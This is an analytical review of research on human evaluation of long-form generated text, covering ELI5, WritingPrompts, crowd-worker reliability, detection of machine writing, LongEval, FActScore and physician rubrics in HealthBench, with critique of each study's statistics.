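These calculations treat every judgement as independent, which is unlikely with only 20 raters. If one student made 30 of the choices and always favoured the answer with fewer repetitions, those choices would carry less information than 30 choices by different people. The true uncertainty is probably larger than calculated, which makes the small preference for relevant documents even less convincing but hardly affects the large preference for human answers. Even if the 167 choices contained only as much information as 42 independent ones, that large preference would still be about 4.2 standard errors from an even split.

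### Equal answers or insensitive raters

Raters may show no preference because two answers are equally good, or because they can't tell which is better. Laboratories deal with the same ambiguity by running a positive control, a sample they know contains the target substance, to check that the test can detect it.

The comparison with human answers works as a positive control. There was good reason to expect a difference, since for every model in Fan and colleagues' 2019 study, crowd workers had preferred the human answer in at least 85.5% of pairs. Krishna and colleagues' raters also saw a large difference, so they were not choosing at random.

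The students also detected a subtler difference, between answers from the same model at two sampling settings. They found the 90% version more coherent 79 times and the 60% version 42 times, with 37 ties.

Relevant documents should mainly improve accuracy, but neither comparison shows that the raters could recognise a modest improvement in it. The raters made too few judgements of factual correctness to settle this. At the 60% setting, the researchers collected only 21, of which 10 favoured relevant documents, two favoured random ones and nine were ties. At the 90% setting, 23 favoured relevant documents, 29 favoured random ones and 30 were ties. The paper warns against drawing conclusions from the smaller set. Roy still writes that random documents had no measurable effect on factual correctness, but 103 judgements are weak evidence for that, especially when the two settings lean in opposite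 directions.

On the main question, raters with a preference chose answers generated with relevant documents 55% of the time at the 60% setting, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 63%. Combining the two settings gives 130 choices for relevant documents and 127 against, with an interval of about 44% to 57%. A large benefit is therefore very unlikely, but a small one is possible. Both intervals again assume independent judgements.

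### The same control with later models

Later models do respond to relevant documents. In *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave models 271 ELI5 questions with documents of varying relevance. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, wrote answers averaging 219 words without documents. Both relevant and random documents shortened the answers to about 180 words, but only relevant ones made the wording much less predictable to another language model, probably because GPT-3.5 picked up specific names and details from them. Answers written with random documents otherwise resembled those written with none.

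Raters then checked answers to 100 of the questions sentence by sentence against one set of documents. They judged that the documents fully supported 85% of GPT-3.5's sentences when the model had seen the documents, and 22% when it had not. This is good evidence that the model used the documents, but these raters did not judge whether this improved its answers.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the 2021 system had learned to ignore documents because the ones it saw in training rarely contained relevant information and it could memorise answers instead. A model today may have the opposite problem. *In RAG We Trust* (2026), a study of short factual questions, describes a model instructed to answer only from the text provided. Given true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions correctly without any passages. The random-document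 control is still useful, but researchers now need to run it on each new system, with the instructions that the system will receive in use.

### What the raters found difficult

After the comparisons, Krishna and colleagues interviewed some of the raters, who described two main difficulties. One was that they often didn't know the subject. ELI5 covers history, politics, biology and many other subjects, and the computer science students had trouble judging whether the answers were correct. They could look things up, but said that subject specialists would be better raters. A later study used specialists in seven fields.

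Length also made the answers hard to compare. Raters said that many pairs required careful concentration, especially when part of an answer was right and the rest contradicted or repeated it. One question asked why the first second sometimes seems longer when you glance at a clock. The system correctly named the effect, chronostasis, but then confused the clock's second hand with the second of two hands and claimed that it moves more than "the first". If the other answer is coherent but vague, two careful raters could easily disagree, with one giving credit for the correct term and the other rejecting the answer for the nonsense that follows.

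These difficulties are plausible, and they match what happened with crowd workers on Storium. But the paper's abstract calls the human evaluations used for other kinds of generated text "unreliable" for long-form question answering. Testing that claim requires knowing how often two raters choose the same answer, or how often one rater makes the same choice twice. Krishna and colleagues had only one person judge each pair, as Xu and colleagues point out, so nobody can calculate inter-rater agreement. The interviews show that raters found the task hard, but not that their answers were unreliable.

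Raters preferred human answers by similar margins at both settings, so their judgements were reliable enough to rank the system against people. They may still have disagreed on many individual pairs. If two raters each picked the human answer 68% of the time, the model's 14% and a tie 18%, but chose independently on each pair, they would agree about 51% of the time (0.68² + 0.14² + 0.18²), with a kappa of 0. A clear overall preference can therefore occur with almost any level of agreement beyond chance.

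### More help for the rater

OpenAI soon obtained the missing figure with a more elaborate procedure. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web and support their answers with quoted passages. They told raters to judge whether a reliable passage or common knowledge supported each claim, so the raters didn't have to research the subject themselves. Most raters had a university degree, and all went through a paid trial of several hours. Each comparison took about ten minutes on average, five times as long as in the student study.

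Two raters agreed 73% of the time, with half credit when only one chose a tie. If raters pick each side equally often and rarely choose a tie, chance agreement on this measure is about 50%, which would make kappa roughly 0.46. That kappa is well below the conventional standard for reliable data, but much higher than the crowd workers achieved on Storium. The result doesn't show which part of the procedure helped, or how reliable the students were.

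However, a rater who checks claims against the supporting passages may miss an error in the quoted source, and may not notice that an answer leaves out something important.

Nakano and colleagues also compared their best model with the highest-voted Reddit answers. For this test they removed the citations and gave new raters much shorter instructions, so the 73% doesn't apply to it. The raters preferred the model's answers 69% of the time, counting ties as half. Krishna and colleagues' system scored 23% on the same measure. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the students had compared that system with the longest human answer rather than the most popular one, but the gap is far too large for this difference to explain all of it.

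This reversal removes the positive control that made the student study interpretable. Researchers can no longer assume that a Reddit answer is better than a model's, so if raters show no preference between two current models, a comparison with Reddit won't show whether the raters are paying attention. A better test would pair a good answer with a copy containing deliberate factual errors, which would also directly measure how sensitive raters are to accuracy.

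### Simpler tasks and real use

Krishna and colleagues concluded that human evaluation was necessary despite its difficulties, and proposed two ways to improve it. One was to give raters simpler tasks. Their example was *RoFT* (2020), a game that starts with a sentence written by a person and reveals the text one sentence at a time. After each sentence, the player decides whether a machine has taken over the writing. The number of machine-written sentences that fool players measures the system's quality.

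This makes long text easier to handle, but it tests whether an answer seems human, and question answering needs a test of whether the answer is correct. The system's answer about shampoo wrongly gives hydrogen peroxide as the usual foaming agent. A player who knows no chemistry could easily believe that a person wrote this, since people on Reddit also write false things. A system could therefore do well in the game by making its errors sound human.

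A better way to simplify the task is to keep asking about accuracy but have raters judge less text at a time. When Chen and colleagues' raters judged whether documents supported a single sentence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71, just inside the range conventionally treated as tentatively usable. Earlier in 2023, *LongEval* had tested a similar approach on long summaries. But judging sentences separately can't show whether an answer as a whole is complete or easy to follow. Nakano and colleagues doubted that their own comparisons could easily be split into much simpler tasks, although they thought the idea worth pursuing.

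The other proposal was to evaluate systems in real use, as Akoury and colleagues had done with authors on Storium. This was unusual at the time. According to *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey that Krishna and colleagues cite, researchers assessed almost all kinds of generated text by asking people to rate its quality directly.

Evaluating answers in real use would solve part of the problem for question answering. A person who asked why boats are white wants to understand the answer and can tell whether it addresses what puzzled them. But unlike a Storium author, who already knows the plot, people usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they may be satisfied with a clear explanation that is wrong. Someone would still need to check the facts, unless people act on the answer and the result exposes the mistake.

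## WritingPrompts: crowd workers and teachers rate the same stories

The students in the ELI5 study clearly preferred human answers, which made their other judgements easier to interpret. Story researchers often left out this comparison with human writing. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) surveyed 45 papers and found that the most common design was to ask crowd workers for Likert ratings of a model's stories and report the averages. The researchers gave this task to both crowd workers and English teachers, and had both groups rate human stories too, which should score higher. Two of the researchers had worked on the Storium study, where most crowd workers had not read the context.

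### Two hundred story openings

The stories came from WritingPrompts, a collection of 303,358 stories that Reddit users wrote in response to short prompts. Karpinska and colleagues picked 200 prompts at random and took one human story for each. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on other stories from the collection and used it to generate stories for the same prompts. They cut every story to at most 150 words, ending on a full sentence, so that the human and GPT-2 stories were similar in length. For most human stories, raters therefore read only the opening and could not judge whether the whole plot worked.

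Three raters scored each text from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Only the ends of the scale had labels ("lowest" and "highest"). Crowd workers earned $0.20 per story, and each crowd experiment used new workers so that nobody judged the same story twice. These were the main average ratings, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets:

| Raters and stories | Grammar | Coherence | Relevance | Likability |
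|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, human stories, day 1 | 4.00 (0.21) | 4.11 (0.14) | 3.71 (0.27) | 3.37 (0.11) |
| Crowd, human stories, day 2 | 3.86 (−0.03) | 3.92 (−0.03) | 3.71 (0.02) | 3.73 (−0.04) |
| Crowd, human stories, day 3 | 3.98 (0.18) | 4.05 (0.13) | 3.46 (0.26) | 3.42 (0.07) |
| Crowd, GPT-2 stories | 3.94 (0.11) | 3.82 (0.05) | 3.44 (0.10) | 3.42 (0.02) |
| Crowd, side by side: human | 3.83 (0.13) | 3.83 (0.07) | 3.49 (0.20) | 3.48 (0.03) |
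| Crowd, side by side: GPT-2 | 3.82 (0.10) | 3.39 (0.04) | 2.70 (0.06) | 2.99 (−0.04) |
| Teachers, human stories | 4.50 (0.19) | 4.38 (0.14) | 3.82 (0.25) | 3.69 (−0.01) |
| Teachers, GPT-2 stories | 4.56 (0.00) | 3.73 (0.17) | 2.54 (0.54) | 2.96 (−0.07) |

### Good records and fast workers

Researchers often try to exclude careless workers by requiring a good record on Mechanical Turk. Karpinska and colleagues tested this on the human stories. With no requirements, alpha for coherence was 0.02. An approval rate above 90% raised it to 0.06, and a minimum of 1,000 approved tasks raised it to 0.08. Limiting the task to workers in English-speaking countries helped more, raising alpha to 0.14 for coherence and from 0.18 to 0.27 for relevance. Approval rates are a weak filter because clients rarely reject work. By one estimate, 95% of workers have a rate of 98% or higher.

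The researchers kept these requirements and ran the task on two more days, with the same stories but different workers. On the second day, agreement was no better than chance on any quality. On the third, the average relevance rating was a quarter of a point lower than before.

The study also measured how long workers actually spent on each story, using the same method as the Storium study. Mechanical Turk recorded an average of 360 seconds per story, but the real average was 22 seconds and the median was 13. Just reading one of these texts at an ordinary pace takes about half a minute.

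Removing every worker whose median time was under 40 seconds eliminated 42% of the ratings on average, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. Even among workers with a 99% approval rate and 10,000 approved tasks, 35% of the ratings came from workers this fast. On the second day, removing the fast workers raised the average for coherence from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38, but raised relevance only from 3.71 to 3.74.

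Average times would not have shown this. On the first day, crowd workers averaged 135 seconds per human-written story, almost twice as long as the teachers. A few workers who leave a task open while they do something else can raise an average a lot.

### One story or two

When crowd workers saw only GPT-2's stories, they rated them almost as highly as other workers had rated the human ones. The human stories were rated on three different days, and researchers running the same study could have reported different weaknesses in GPT-2 depending on which day's ratings they used. GPT-2 was significantly worse in coherence and relevance compared with the first day's ratings, in relevance and likability compared with the second day's, and only in coherence compared with the third day's.

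Every comparison found at least one significant difference between the ratings of human and GPT-2 stories, so the paper's conclusion that workers failed to distinguish them is slightly too strong, though the largest difference was only 0.31 points. Comparing ratings from different groups of workers could even make GPT-2's stories seem more coherent than the human ones. Workers outside the main English-speaking countries gave the human stories 3.45 for coherence, while workers inside those countries gave GPT-2's stories 3.82.

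Karpinska and colleagues then put a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt into one task and asked workers to rate both. GPT-2's average relevance rating fell from 3.44 to 2.70, and its average coherence rating fell from 3.82 to 3.39. The human stories now led by 0.79 points for relevance, 0.49 for likability and 0.44 for coherence. The grammar ratings were still tied, which is plausible because GPT-2's grammar was generally good.

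The researchers attribute this to calibration. A worker who has seen only GPT-2's stories doesn't know how good a story in this task can be. If every story strays from its prompt, one that strays a little less may seem to deserve a 4. Seeing a human-written story alongside it gives the worker a standard to judge it against.

Workers still agreed little with each other when they saw both stories, with alpha for the GPT-2 stories between −0.04 and 0.10. With 600 ratings for each kind of story, the averages can differ clearly even when individual ratings are mostly noise, so side-by-side rating can show which system is better but not which individual stories failed. It may also exaggerate the difference, if workers mark a story down because a better one is next to it. It is therefore unclear whether 3.44 or 2.70 is the right score for GPT-2's relevance.

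### Three English teachers

The teachers came from the researchers' personal networks, and each had a degree or certificate in teaching English as a foreign language. They rated the 200 human stories first and the 200 GPT-2 stories a week later, using the same form as the crowd workers. Nobody told them that a machine had written the second set.

The teachers rated the human-written stories higher than the machine-generated ones for coherence (4.38 against 3.73), relevance (3.82 against 2.54) and likability (3.69 against 2.96), even though they saw the two kinds separately.

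The paper's text compares the teachers' scores for GPT-2 with the wrong crowd averages of 4.11 for coherence, 3.71 for relevance and 3.37 for likability. According to the paper's table, those are the crowd's first-day scores for human stories, and its scores for GPT-2 were 3.82, 3.44 and 3.42. The correction matters most for coherence, where the teachers scored GPT-2 only 0.09 points below the crowd, not 0.38. The teachers' scores had a larger gap between human and GPT-2 stories than the crowd's in both coherence and relevance. In coherence, this was mainly because they rated the human stories higher, and in relevance, mainly because they rated GPT-2 lower. They scored GPT-2 higher than the crowd did for grammar, at 4.56 against 3.94, so they weren't simply stricter.

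The teachers didn't agree with each other much either. For the coherence of human stories, their alpha was 0.14, the same as the crowd's on the first day. Their highest alpha was 0.54, for the relevance of GPT-2's stories, still below the conventional minimum of 0.67. For GPT-2's grammar, alpha was 0.00, although all three teachers gave the same score to about a quarter of the stories. This resembles the kappa paradox, because most grammar scores were close to the top of the scale. When the teachers moved to machine-written text, their alpha fell for grammar but more than doubled for relevance, although the paper states that their agreement fell.

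### Teaching experience or practice

The experiment can't establish that teachers are better raters because of their training, since their far greater practice or their experience of both kinds of story could also explain their results. The same three teachers rated both the human and the GPT-2 stories, while every crowd experiment used new people. Each teacher had already rated 200 human stories before reaching the first GPT-2 one. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, and most crowd workers rated only one or two.

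The side-by-side experiment suggests how much the last of these matters. Crowd workers who saw both kinds of story found gaps in coherence, relevance and likability that were 62% to 68% as large as the teachers' gaps. Much of the teachers' apparent advantage may therefore come from the design of the experiment. A direct test would give GPT-2's stories to teachers who had not seen the human ones. Reversing the order for some teachers would also help, since all of them rated GPT-2's stories second and may have been more tired or bored by then.

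The researchers repeated the study with three certified teachers from Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers. The teachers also rated the human stories first. They gave the human stories 4.55 for coherence and GPT-2's 3.99. They also rated the human stories significantly higher for relevance and likability, though some scores differ between two tables in the appendix.

The gaps were similar in the two groups of teachers, but the second group gave the same GPT-2 stories a higher relevance score (3.02, compared with 2.54 from the first). If a new model scored 3.0 with a third group, that score wouldn't show whether the model was better than GPT-2 unless the group had also rated some of the old stories.

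Three ratings each for 200 stories cost $144 on Mechanical Turk, $187.50 with the first group of teachers and $262.50 with the second group, from Upwork. But if a researcher must discard 42% of the crowd's ratings, each remaining rating costs about $0.41, compared with $0.31 for the first group of teachers and $0.44 for the second. Teachers take longer to find, and the Upwork study took about a week. With only three teachers, one unusual rater has a large influence on every average.

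### Slow reading and honest disagreement

The teachers averaged 70 seconds per human story and 87 seconds per GPT-2 story. Because they assumed that a person had written the text, they spent time trying to work out what the author had meant by its stranger passages. This made coherence the hardest quality to rate. Relevance was the easiest, since many of GPT-2's stories strayed from the prompt almost immediately. Crowd workers spent longer on human stories, averaging 135 seconds compared with 92 for GPT-2's, although these averages are a poor guide to how long they spent reading.

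To find out why the teachers disagreed, the researchers met with two of them to discuss 60 cases where their scores differed most. The cases covered ten human and ten GPT-2 stories for each of grammar, coherence and relevance. The researchers left out likability, which they considered a matter of taste. The teachers first rated each story again without seeing their old scores. In about a fifth of cases, the original disagreement came from a simple lapse.

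The other disagreements often had a reason. In one, a teacher had marked down slang as ungrammatical, while the other thought it suited the prompt. Sometimes one teacher didn't know something the story relied on, like the raters in the study by Amidei and colleagues who had never watched *Doctor Who*. After discussion, the teachers agreed on 80% of the stories, and the remaining differences were due to how strict each teacher was.

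Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than agreement between people who rate separately, because one person may defer to the other. But the meeting revealed questions that better instructions could settle, such as how to treat slang, and the teachers asked for a standard rubric.

### When researchers ask raters to skim

Getting crowd workers to read carefully is harder when the stories are longer. *Re3* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which GPT-3 planned, drafted and revised stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words. Crowd workers compared each story with one that GPT-3 had written without the system. They received $1.50 per task, with instructions to "quickly read or skim" both stories and an estimated time of five minutes for the whole task. Reading two such stories at an ordinary pace takes 16 to 20 minutes, so a worker who did so would have earned about $5 an hour.

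Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.05 to 0.20 in the main comparisons. Yang and colleagues expected low agreement and accepted it so that they could evaluate more stories. They describe evaluation as the greatest barrier to generating longer stories. The workers still judged 60% of the system's stories to have a coherent plot, compared with 46% of the others, a statistically significant difference. Readers can probably tell quickly when a story departs from its premise.

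Readers who skim are less likely to notice a contradiction between two distant passages. One component of the system was meant to find and correct contradictions about characters, such as a change of occupation. Removing it made almost no difference to the ratings. Yang and colleagues conclude that the component contributed little, and it did perform poorly at detecting contradictions in a separate test. But even if it had worked well, workers who skimmed might not have noticed the difference.

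### Telling human from machine text

The workers in that study also thought that a person had written about 80% of the system's stories. Some researchers use such judgements to measure quality, as in the game RoFT. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested how well crowd workers can tell human writing from machine writing. They showed each of 780 workers five passages (stories, news articles or recipes), some written by people and the rest by either GPT-2 or GPT-3. Workers marked each passage as definitely or possibly human-written, or possibly or definitely machine-written, and explained their answer.

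Workers correctly identified whether a person or a machine had written a text 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time with GPT-3, the same as guessing. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. Workers had not become less confident, as about half of all answers were still "definitely" human or "definitely" machine.

The workers' explanations help show why they did badly. In a sample of 150 explanations about GPT-3 and human passages, comments about form, such as spelling and style, were nearly twice as common as comments about content. But GPT-3 wrote fluently, so errors in spelling or grammar were no longer a useful sign of machine writing. They also used the same features to justify opposite answers. GPT-3 wrote a story about a pirate who would rather be at home with his wife and son, and one worker argued that a machine couldn't understand such a wish.

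Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on 1,170 new workers, all with GPT-3:

| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Written advice on what to look for | 52% |
| Three practice passages with the answers explained | 55% |
| Three pairs of human and machine passages, also explained | 53% |

Only the practice passages made a significant difference overall, and the improvement wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes separately. Trained workers paid more attention to content, which made up half of their comments instead of a quarter. They also became more confident than their accuracy justified. For stories, the share of "definitely" answers rose from 48% to 64%, while accuracy rose from 48% to 57%.

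Workers who can't identify the source of a text may still judge its quality well. In *The Next Chapter*, Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023) asked crowd workers and university volunteers to rate stories by GPT-3, several smaller models and people. Each crowd task included two control stories to catch careless workers. For 20 prompts from WritingPrompts, the crowd rated coherence at 4.67 for GPT-3 and 4.22 for the human stories. The volunteers, who rated stories for a different 20 prompts, gave 4.65 and 4.07. Both groups rated the smaller models much lower, at about 3.1 or below, so they could recognise incoherent stories.

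The comparison was unfair to the human writers because Xie and colleagues had cut the human stories to ten sentences, which removed many of the endings. Even so, researchers can no longer treat a higher score for human stories as a sign that raters are paying attention, as Karpinska and colleagues did. Stronger models had already caused the same problem for ELI5.

### People who often write with chatbots

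Some people became much better at recognising machine text after reading a lot of it. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge whether non-fiction articles were written by humans or machines. Half were written by models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four people who didn't use language models for writing correctly identified 57% of the machine-written articles, but also mislabelled about half of the human-written ones. Their average confidence was 4 out of 5.

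Five people who often used the models for writing or editing caught 93% of the AI-written articles in the same test and mistook about 4% of the human articles for AI writing. Across five tests with 300 articles in total, their majority vote was wrong once. The later tests included articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, which in one test was instructed to avoid the signs of AI writing that these readers had described.

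Russell and colleagues selected four of the five for their ability, although the title suggests that frequent users in general can do this. After one freelancer did very well in a pilot, they recruited ten more people with similar experience and gave them five difficult articles. Five passed and went on to the full set of 60, where four reached the required 90%, so six of the ten frequent users failed to qualify. The 93% comes from the selection test, so it probably overstates the group's ability, but the other 240 articles were new to them.

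Even the selected readers varied in accuracy. One caught only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles and none of those written to avoid detection, because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human author. These failures did not show in the majority vote. The group did so well partly because each reader relied on different clues. One noticed that the models kept naming people Emily or Sarah, while another checked whether quotations sounded natural.

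The pilot also included 30 human stories from the Reddit forum behind WritingPrompts and 30 written by a model. The four readers who didn't use language models for writing identified 62.5% of the machine-written stories, and the published averages imply that the fifth, who did, identified about 97%. Russell and colleagues don't put much weight on these results, because the Reddit stories were often recognizable by abbreviations, capital letters and crude jokes that the model wasn't told to imitate.

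This skill can bias ratings of quality. A rater who recognises the machine's style knows which stories it wrote, even if the researcher has removed every label. If that rater dislikes machine writing in general, the scores will reflect that dislike as well as the stories.

### Keeping 12 workers out of 200

Researchers can test crowd workers first and keep the best instead of hiring teachers. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) did this for ratings of summaries, starting with 200 workers who already had an approval rate of at least 99%. After some training, each worker judged three summaries on six yes/no questions. The last document included a highlighted instruction to ignore the questions and pick particular answers, to check that workers were reading. Sixty-two workers failed that check. Only 26 made at most one mistake, and 12 of those completed a further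 ten tasks designed to test their stamina.

In a later task, the workers scored how much the information in two summaries overlapped. Eight of the 12 finished it, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.53. Among 276 workers who had not gone through the selection, alpha was 0.08, and removing those who worked fast hardly changed it. Testing workers beforehand therefore improved agreement much more than filtering them out afterwards.

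The whole process cost $514, or about $43 per selected worker. It was cheap partly because the rejected workers earned so little. The first test paid $1, or $2 an hour according to the paper's table. At $15 an hour, that stage would have cost $1,500 in wages instead of $200.

High agreement also didn't guarantee correct answers. Zhang and colleagues compared the selected workers' scores on 50 questions with those of specialists in text generation and found a correlation of 0.03. The sample was so small that the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.61 to 0.65, so this doesn't prove that the workers were wrong, but there is no evidence that they were right either. Twelve people who pass the same test may share the same misunderstanding. The method might also work less well for stories, where the researcher who writes the test has to decide which opinions count as mistakes.

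### Ratings from a chatbot

On the same 50 questions, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the specialists', so a worker who pasted every question into GPT-4 would probably have looked like the best rater in the study. Reiter warns that crowd workers may hand their work to a chatbot. This is a serious problem for screening, because selecting workers for agreement or correct answers could favor those who do this.

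The older checks are also weaker against chatbots. Karpinska and colleagues identified careless workers by how fast they worked, but someone who uses a chatbot can wait a minute before submitting. Clark and colleagues excluded workers whose explanations were vague or copied from the text, and Russell and colleagues asked for a paragraph about each article partly to make sure people had read it. But a chatbot can write a specific, relevant paragraph in seconds.

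Copied ratings would do the most damage in meta-evaluation, such as a test of whether a model judge can replace human raters. If a third of the "human" scores came from the same model, the judge would seem to agree with human raters more than it does. Higher agreement among the workers might also make the data look more reliable.

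## LongEval: raters judge a long text in small units

Even a careful rater who scores a long text as a whole has to turn everything they notice into one number. If a 200-word summary contains two false statements, one rater may give it 4 out of 5 because most of it is right, while another gives it 2 because a summary shouldn't contain any false statements. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) instead had raters judge each summary clause by clause, then calculated its score from those judgments.

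LongEval first surveyed 162 papers that had tested models on collections of long summaries, averaging at least 150 words each. It reports that 73% of the papers had no human evaluation of long summaries; 62% had no human evaluation at all, and 11% had people judge only short summaries. Of the remaining 44 papers, 37 asked raters to judge the whole summary and six asked about smaller units. Several raters judged each summary in 33 of the 44, but only 12 papers reported how well the raters agreed.

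### Three changes to the task

Krishna and colleagues tested their method on 120 summaries from two collections, SQuALITY and PubMed. For SQuALITY, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) hired writers to read science fiction stories of 3,000 to 6,000 words and answer questions about them. One question, about a story in which an agency has made crime nearly impossible, was "What is the CPA and what does it do?" A good answer has to summarise details from several parts of the story. PubMed pairs biomedical articles with their abstracts. People wrote some of the 120 summaries, and models that are now obsolete generated the rest.

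Raters judged only faithfulness, or whether the source states or clearly implies what the summary claims. The researchers tested three changes to the usual procedure:

1. They split each sentence at conjunctions and punctuation. "The thief reached the bar, but the robot refused to serve him" becomes two units. Three raters answered yes or no for each unit, and a rater's score for the summary was the share of units with a yes.
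2. They calculated what the scores would have been if each rater had judged only a random sample of the units.
3. They highlighted up to five sentences in the source that a program had matched to the unit.

| Change | Agreement | Workload | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units instead of whole summaries | Standard deviation between raters fell from 14.0 to 7.8 points out of 100 | One judgement per unit instead of one per summary | Same order of systems |
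| Half of the units instead of all | Standard deviation rose by 30–40% | Half as many judgements | Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores |
| Highlighted sentences | Fleiss' kappa fell from 0.71 to 0.64 | Median time per unit rose from 41 to 48 seconds | 92% correct instead of 93% |

The smaller standard deviation in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because averaging many answers reduces the spread even if the answers are poor. If raters tossed a coin for each of 20 units, their scores would have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 points, which is below 14.0. Different people also gave the two kinds of rating, so the format may not explain the whole improvement.

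Agreement on individual units is better evidence. All three raters gave the same answer for 82% of the units in SQuALITY and 74% in PubMed, compared with 25% for random guessing. Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 for SQuALITY and 0.53 for PubMed. The PubMed figure is below the usual minimum of 0.67, but both are far higher than the crowd workers' agreement on Storium or WritingPrompts.

Careless raters were still unreliable when they judged small units. Krishna and colleagues hired freelancers with experience in writing, editing or teaching, and kept only those who judged at least 85% of clauses correctly in a test where half the clauses contained deliberate errors. When they tried a similar test on Mechanical Turk, workers were right 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15.

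### Judging less and searching less

Judging half of the units saves less than half of the work, because the rater still has to know the source. Reading one of the stories took SQuALITY's writers 20 to 40 minutes. The partial scores correlate highly with the full scores partly because the researchers drew each sample from the same judgements that made up the full score.

Sampling works worst for summaries with few errors. If one of a summary's 20 units is false, a rater who judges half of them has a 50% chance of missing it, and three raters with independent samples have a 12.5% chance of all missing it. Krishna and colleagues thought this mattered little in 2023 because the models they tested made many errors, but it matters more for models that rarely make them.

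Highlighting helped only for the first five units of a summary, where it reduced the median time from 116 to 85 seconds per unit. After that, raters knew the source well enough to manage without it. Part of the problem was that the program's first three suggestions included the right sentence only 61% of the time. But accuracy and agreement were no better when the researchers chose the sentences by hand.

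Highlights help least with false units, because the source may contain nothing to highlight. The rater has to search all of it before concluding that a claim has no support. Krishna and colleagues recommend that raters read the whole source, and warn that relying on highlights could bias their judgements. Their own main experiment may have this weakness, because the raters who judged units also saw highlights, although they were told not to rely on them.

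### What a score of 80% can hide

*FActScore* (2023) describes a similar score with even smaller units, called atomic facts. Each is a short statement with one piece of information, so "She was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" contains two. The score for a text is:

FActScore = number of supported facts / number of facts in the text

Suppose a parent asks a model how to treat a child's fever at home, and the answer makes 20 claims. If raters find support for 16 of them, the answer scores 80%.

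The score counts only the claims in the answer, so it doesn't fall if the answer omits the warning that a newborn with a fever needs a doctor urgently. If the model deleted its four unsupported claims, the score would rise to 100%, even though the warning would still be missing.

Two of the supported claims may also contradict each other. One gives the correct time between doses of paracetamol and the other gives the correct time for ibuprofen, but the answer calls both drugs "the medicine". A rater who checks each claim separately will find both supported, although the parent can't follow both.

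Finally, each unsupported claim lowers the score by five points, however serious the error is. Giving the wrong year for the invention of the thermometer counts as much as recommending ten times the safe dose.

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) found contradictions of this kind in biographies. They asked models from 2023 about people who share a name, and one model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to an American football figure. No such person existed, but the paragraph's FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every fact in it.

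To fix this, they group the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, then check the whole group against that person's page. With human raters, this lowered scores by 8% to 16%. The researchers chose easily confused names, so the drop would probably be smaller for ordinary biographies. Their method also addresses only mistaken identity, so it wouldn't detect a text that gives one person two different birthplaces if the source does too. According to *OpenFActScore* (2025), the original score assumes that the source contains no conflicts and that every fact is equally important.

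### When an answer covers a point

To detect omissions, researchers need a list of what the answer should contain. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) measures the share of facts in a reference text that an answer covers. If the reference for the fever question contains ten facts and the answer covers six of them, the answer scores 60%, regardless of what else it contains.

Someone then has to decide whether a differently worded answer covers a fact. Ardestani and colleagues compared the majority verdict of human raters with that of three model judges and examined their disagreements. In one case, the reference text placed the town of Pittston in Luzerne County. The human raters accepted an answer that described the location correctly without naming the county, but the models did not.

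In a legal example, the reference said that some workers without legal status may be unable to claim compensation for dismissal. The answer said that the Labour Relations Act covers only legal employment. The models counted this as the same principle, but the human raters wanted the connection to be explicit. Neither verdict is clearly wrong, because the general rule may be enough for a lawyer, but a dismissed worker might not realise that it rules out compensation.

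The human raters agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 on one collection and 0.85 on the other. However, they were the researchers who had written the rules, and raters who had only the written instructions might well have agreed less. The raters also judged only 80 pairs of facts from each collection, spending about three minutes on each pair.

In *Judge Like Human Examiners*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give each point in a reference answer a weight of 3, 2 or 1, so that important points count for more. Suppose the reference for the fever question has only three points: the warning about newborns (3), the correct dose (2) and advice to drink water (1). An answer that fully covers only the last two scores (2 + 1) / 6, or 50%. Without weights, it would score 67%. The method applies a separate penalty when an answer contradicts a point.

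Yu and colleagues report better correlations with human judgement, but their main comparison is with rankings by GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the results don't show whether people would agree on the weights. Krishna and colleagues considered weights for LongEval and expected them to be difficult to set, because importance depends on the subject and on what the reader wants.

### Physicians and rubrics

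A rubric can combine required content, weights and penalties. HealthBench, a 2025 collection of health conversations, gives each criterion between −10 and +10 points, so a dangerous recommendation can lower the score far more than a minor omission. Raters only have to decide whether an answer meets each criterion.

Raters often disagree even on a single yes/no criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes/no judgements by 186 physicians, who applied 34 general criteria to models' answers. In most cases, two physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion. They disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Since about 77% of all judgements were positive, two physicians would agree roughly 65% of the time by chance, so kappa is only about 0.36.

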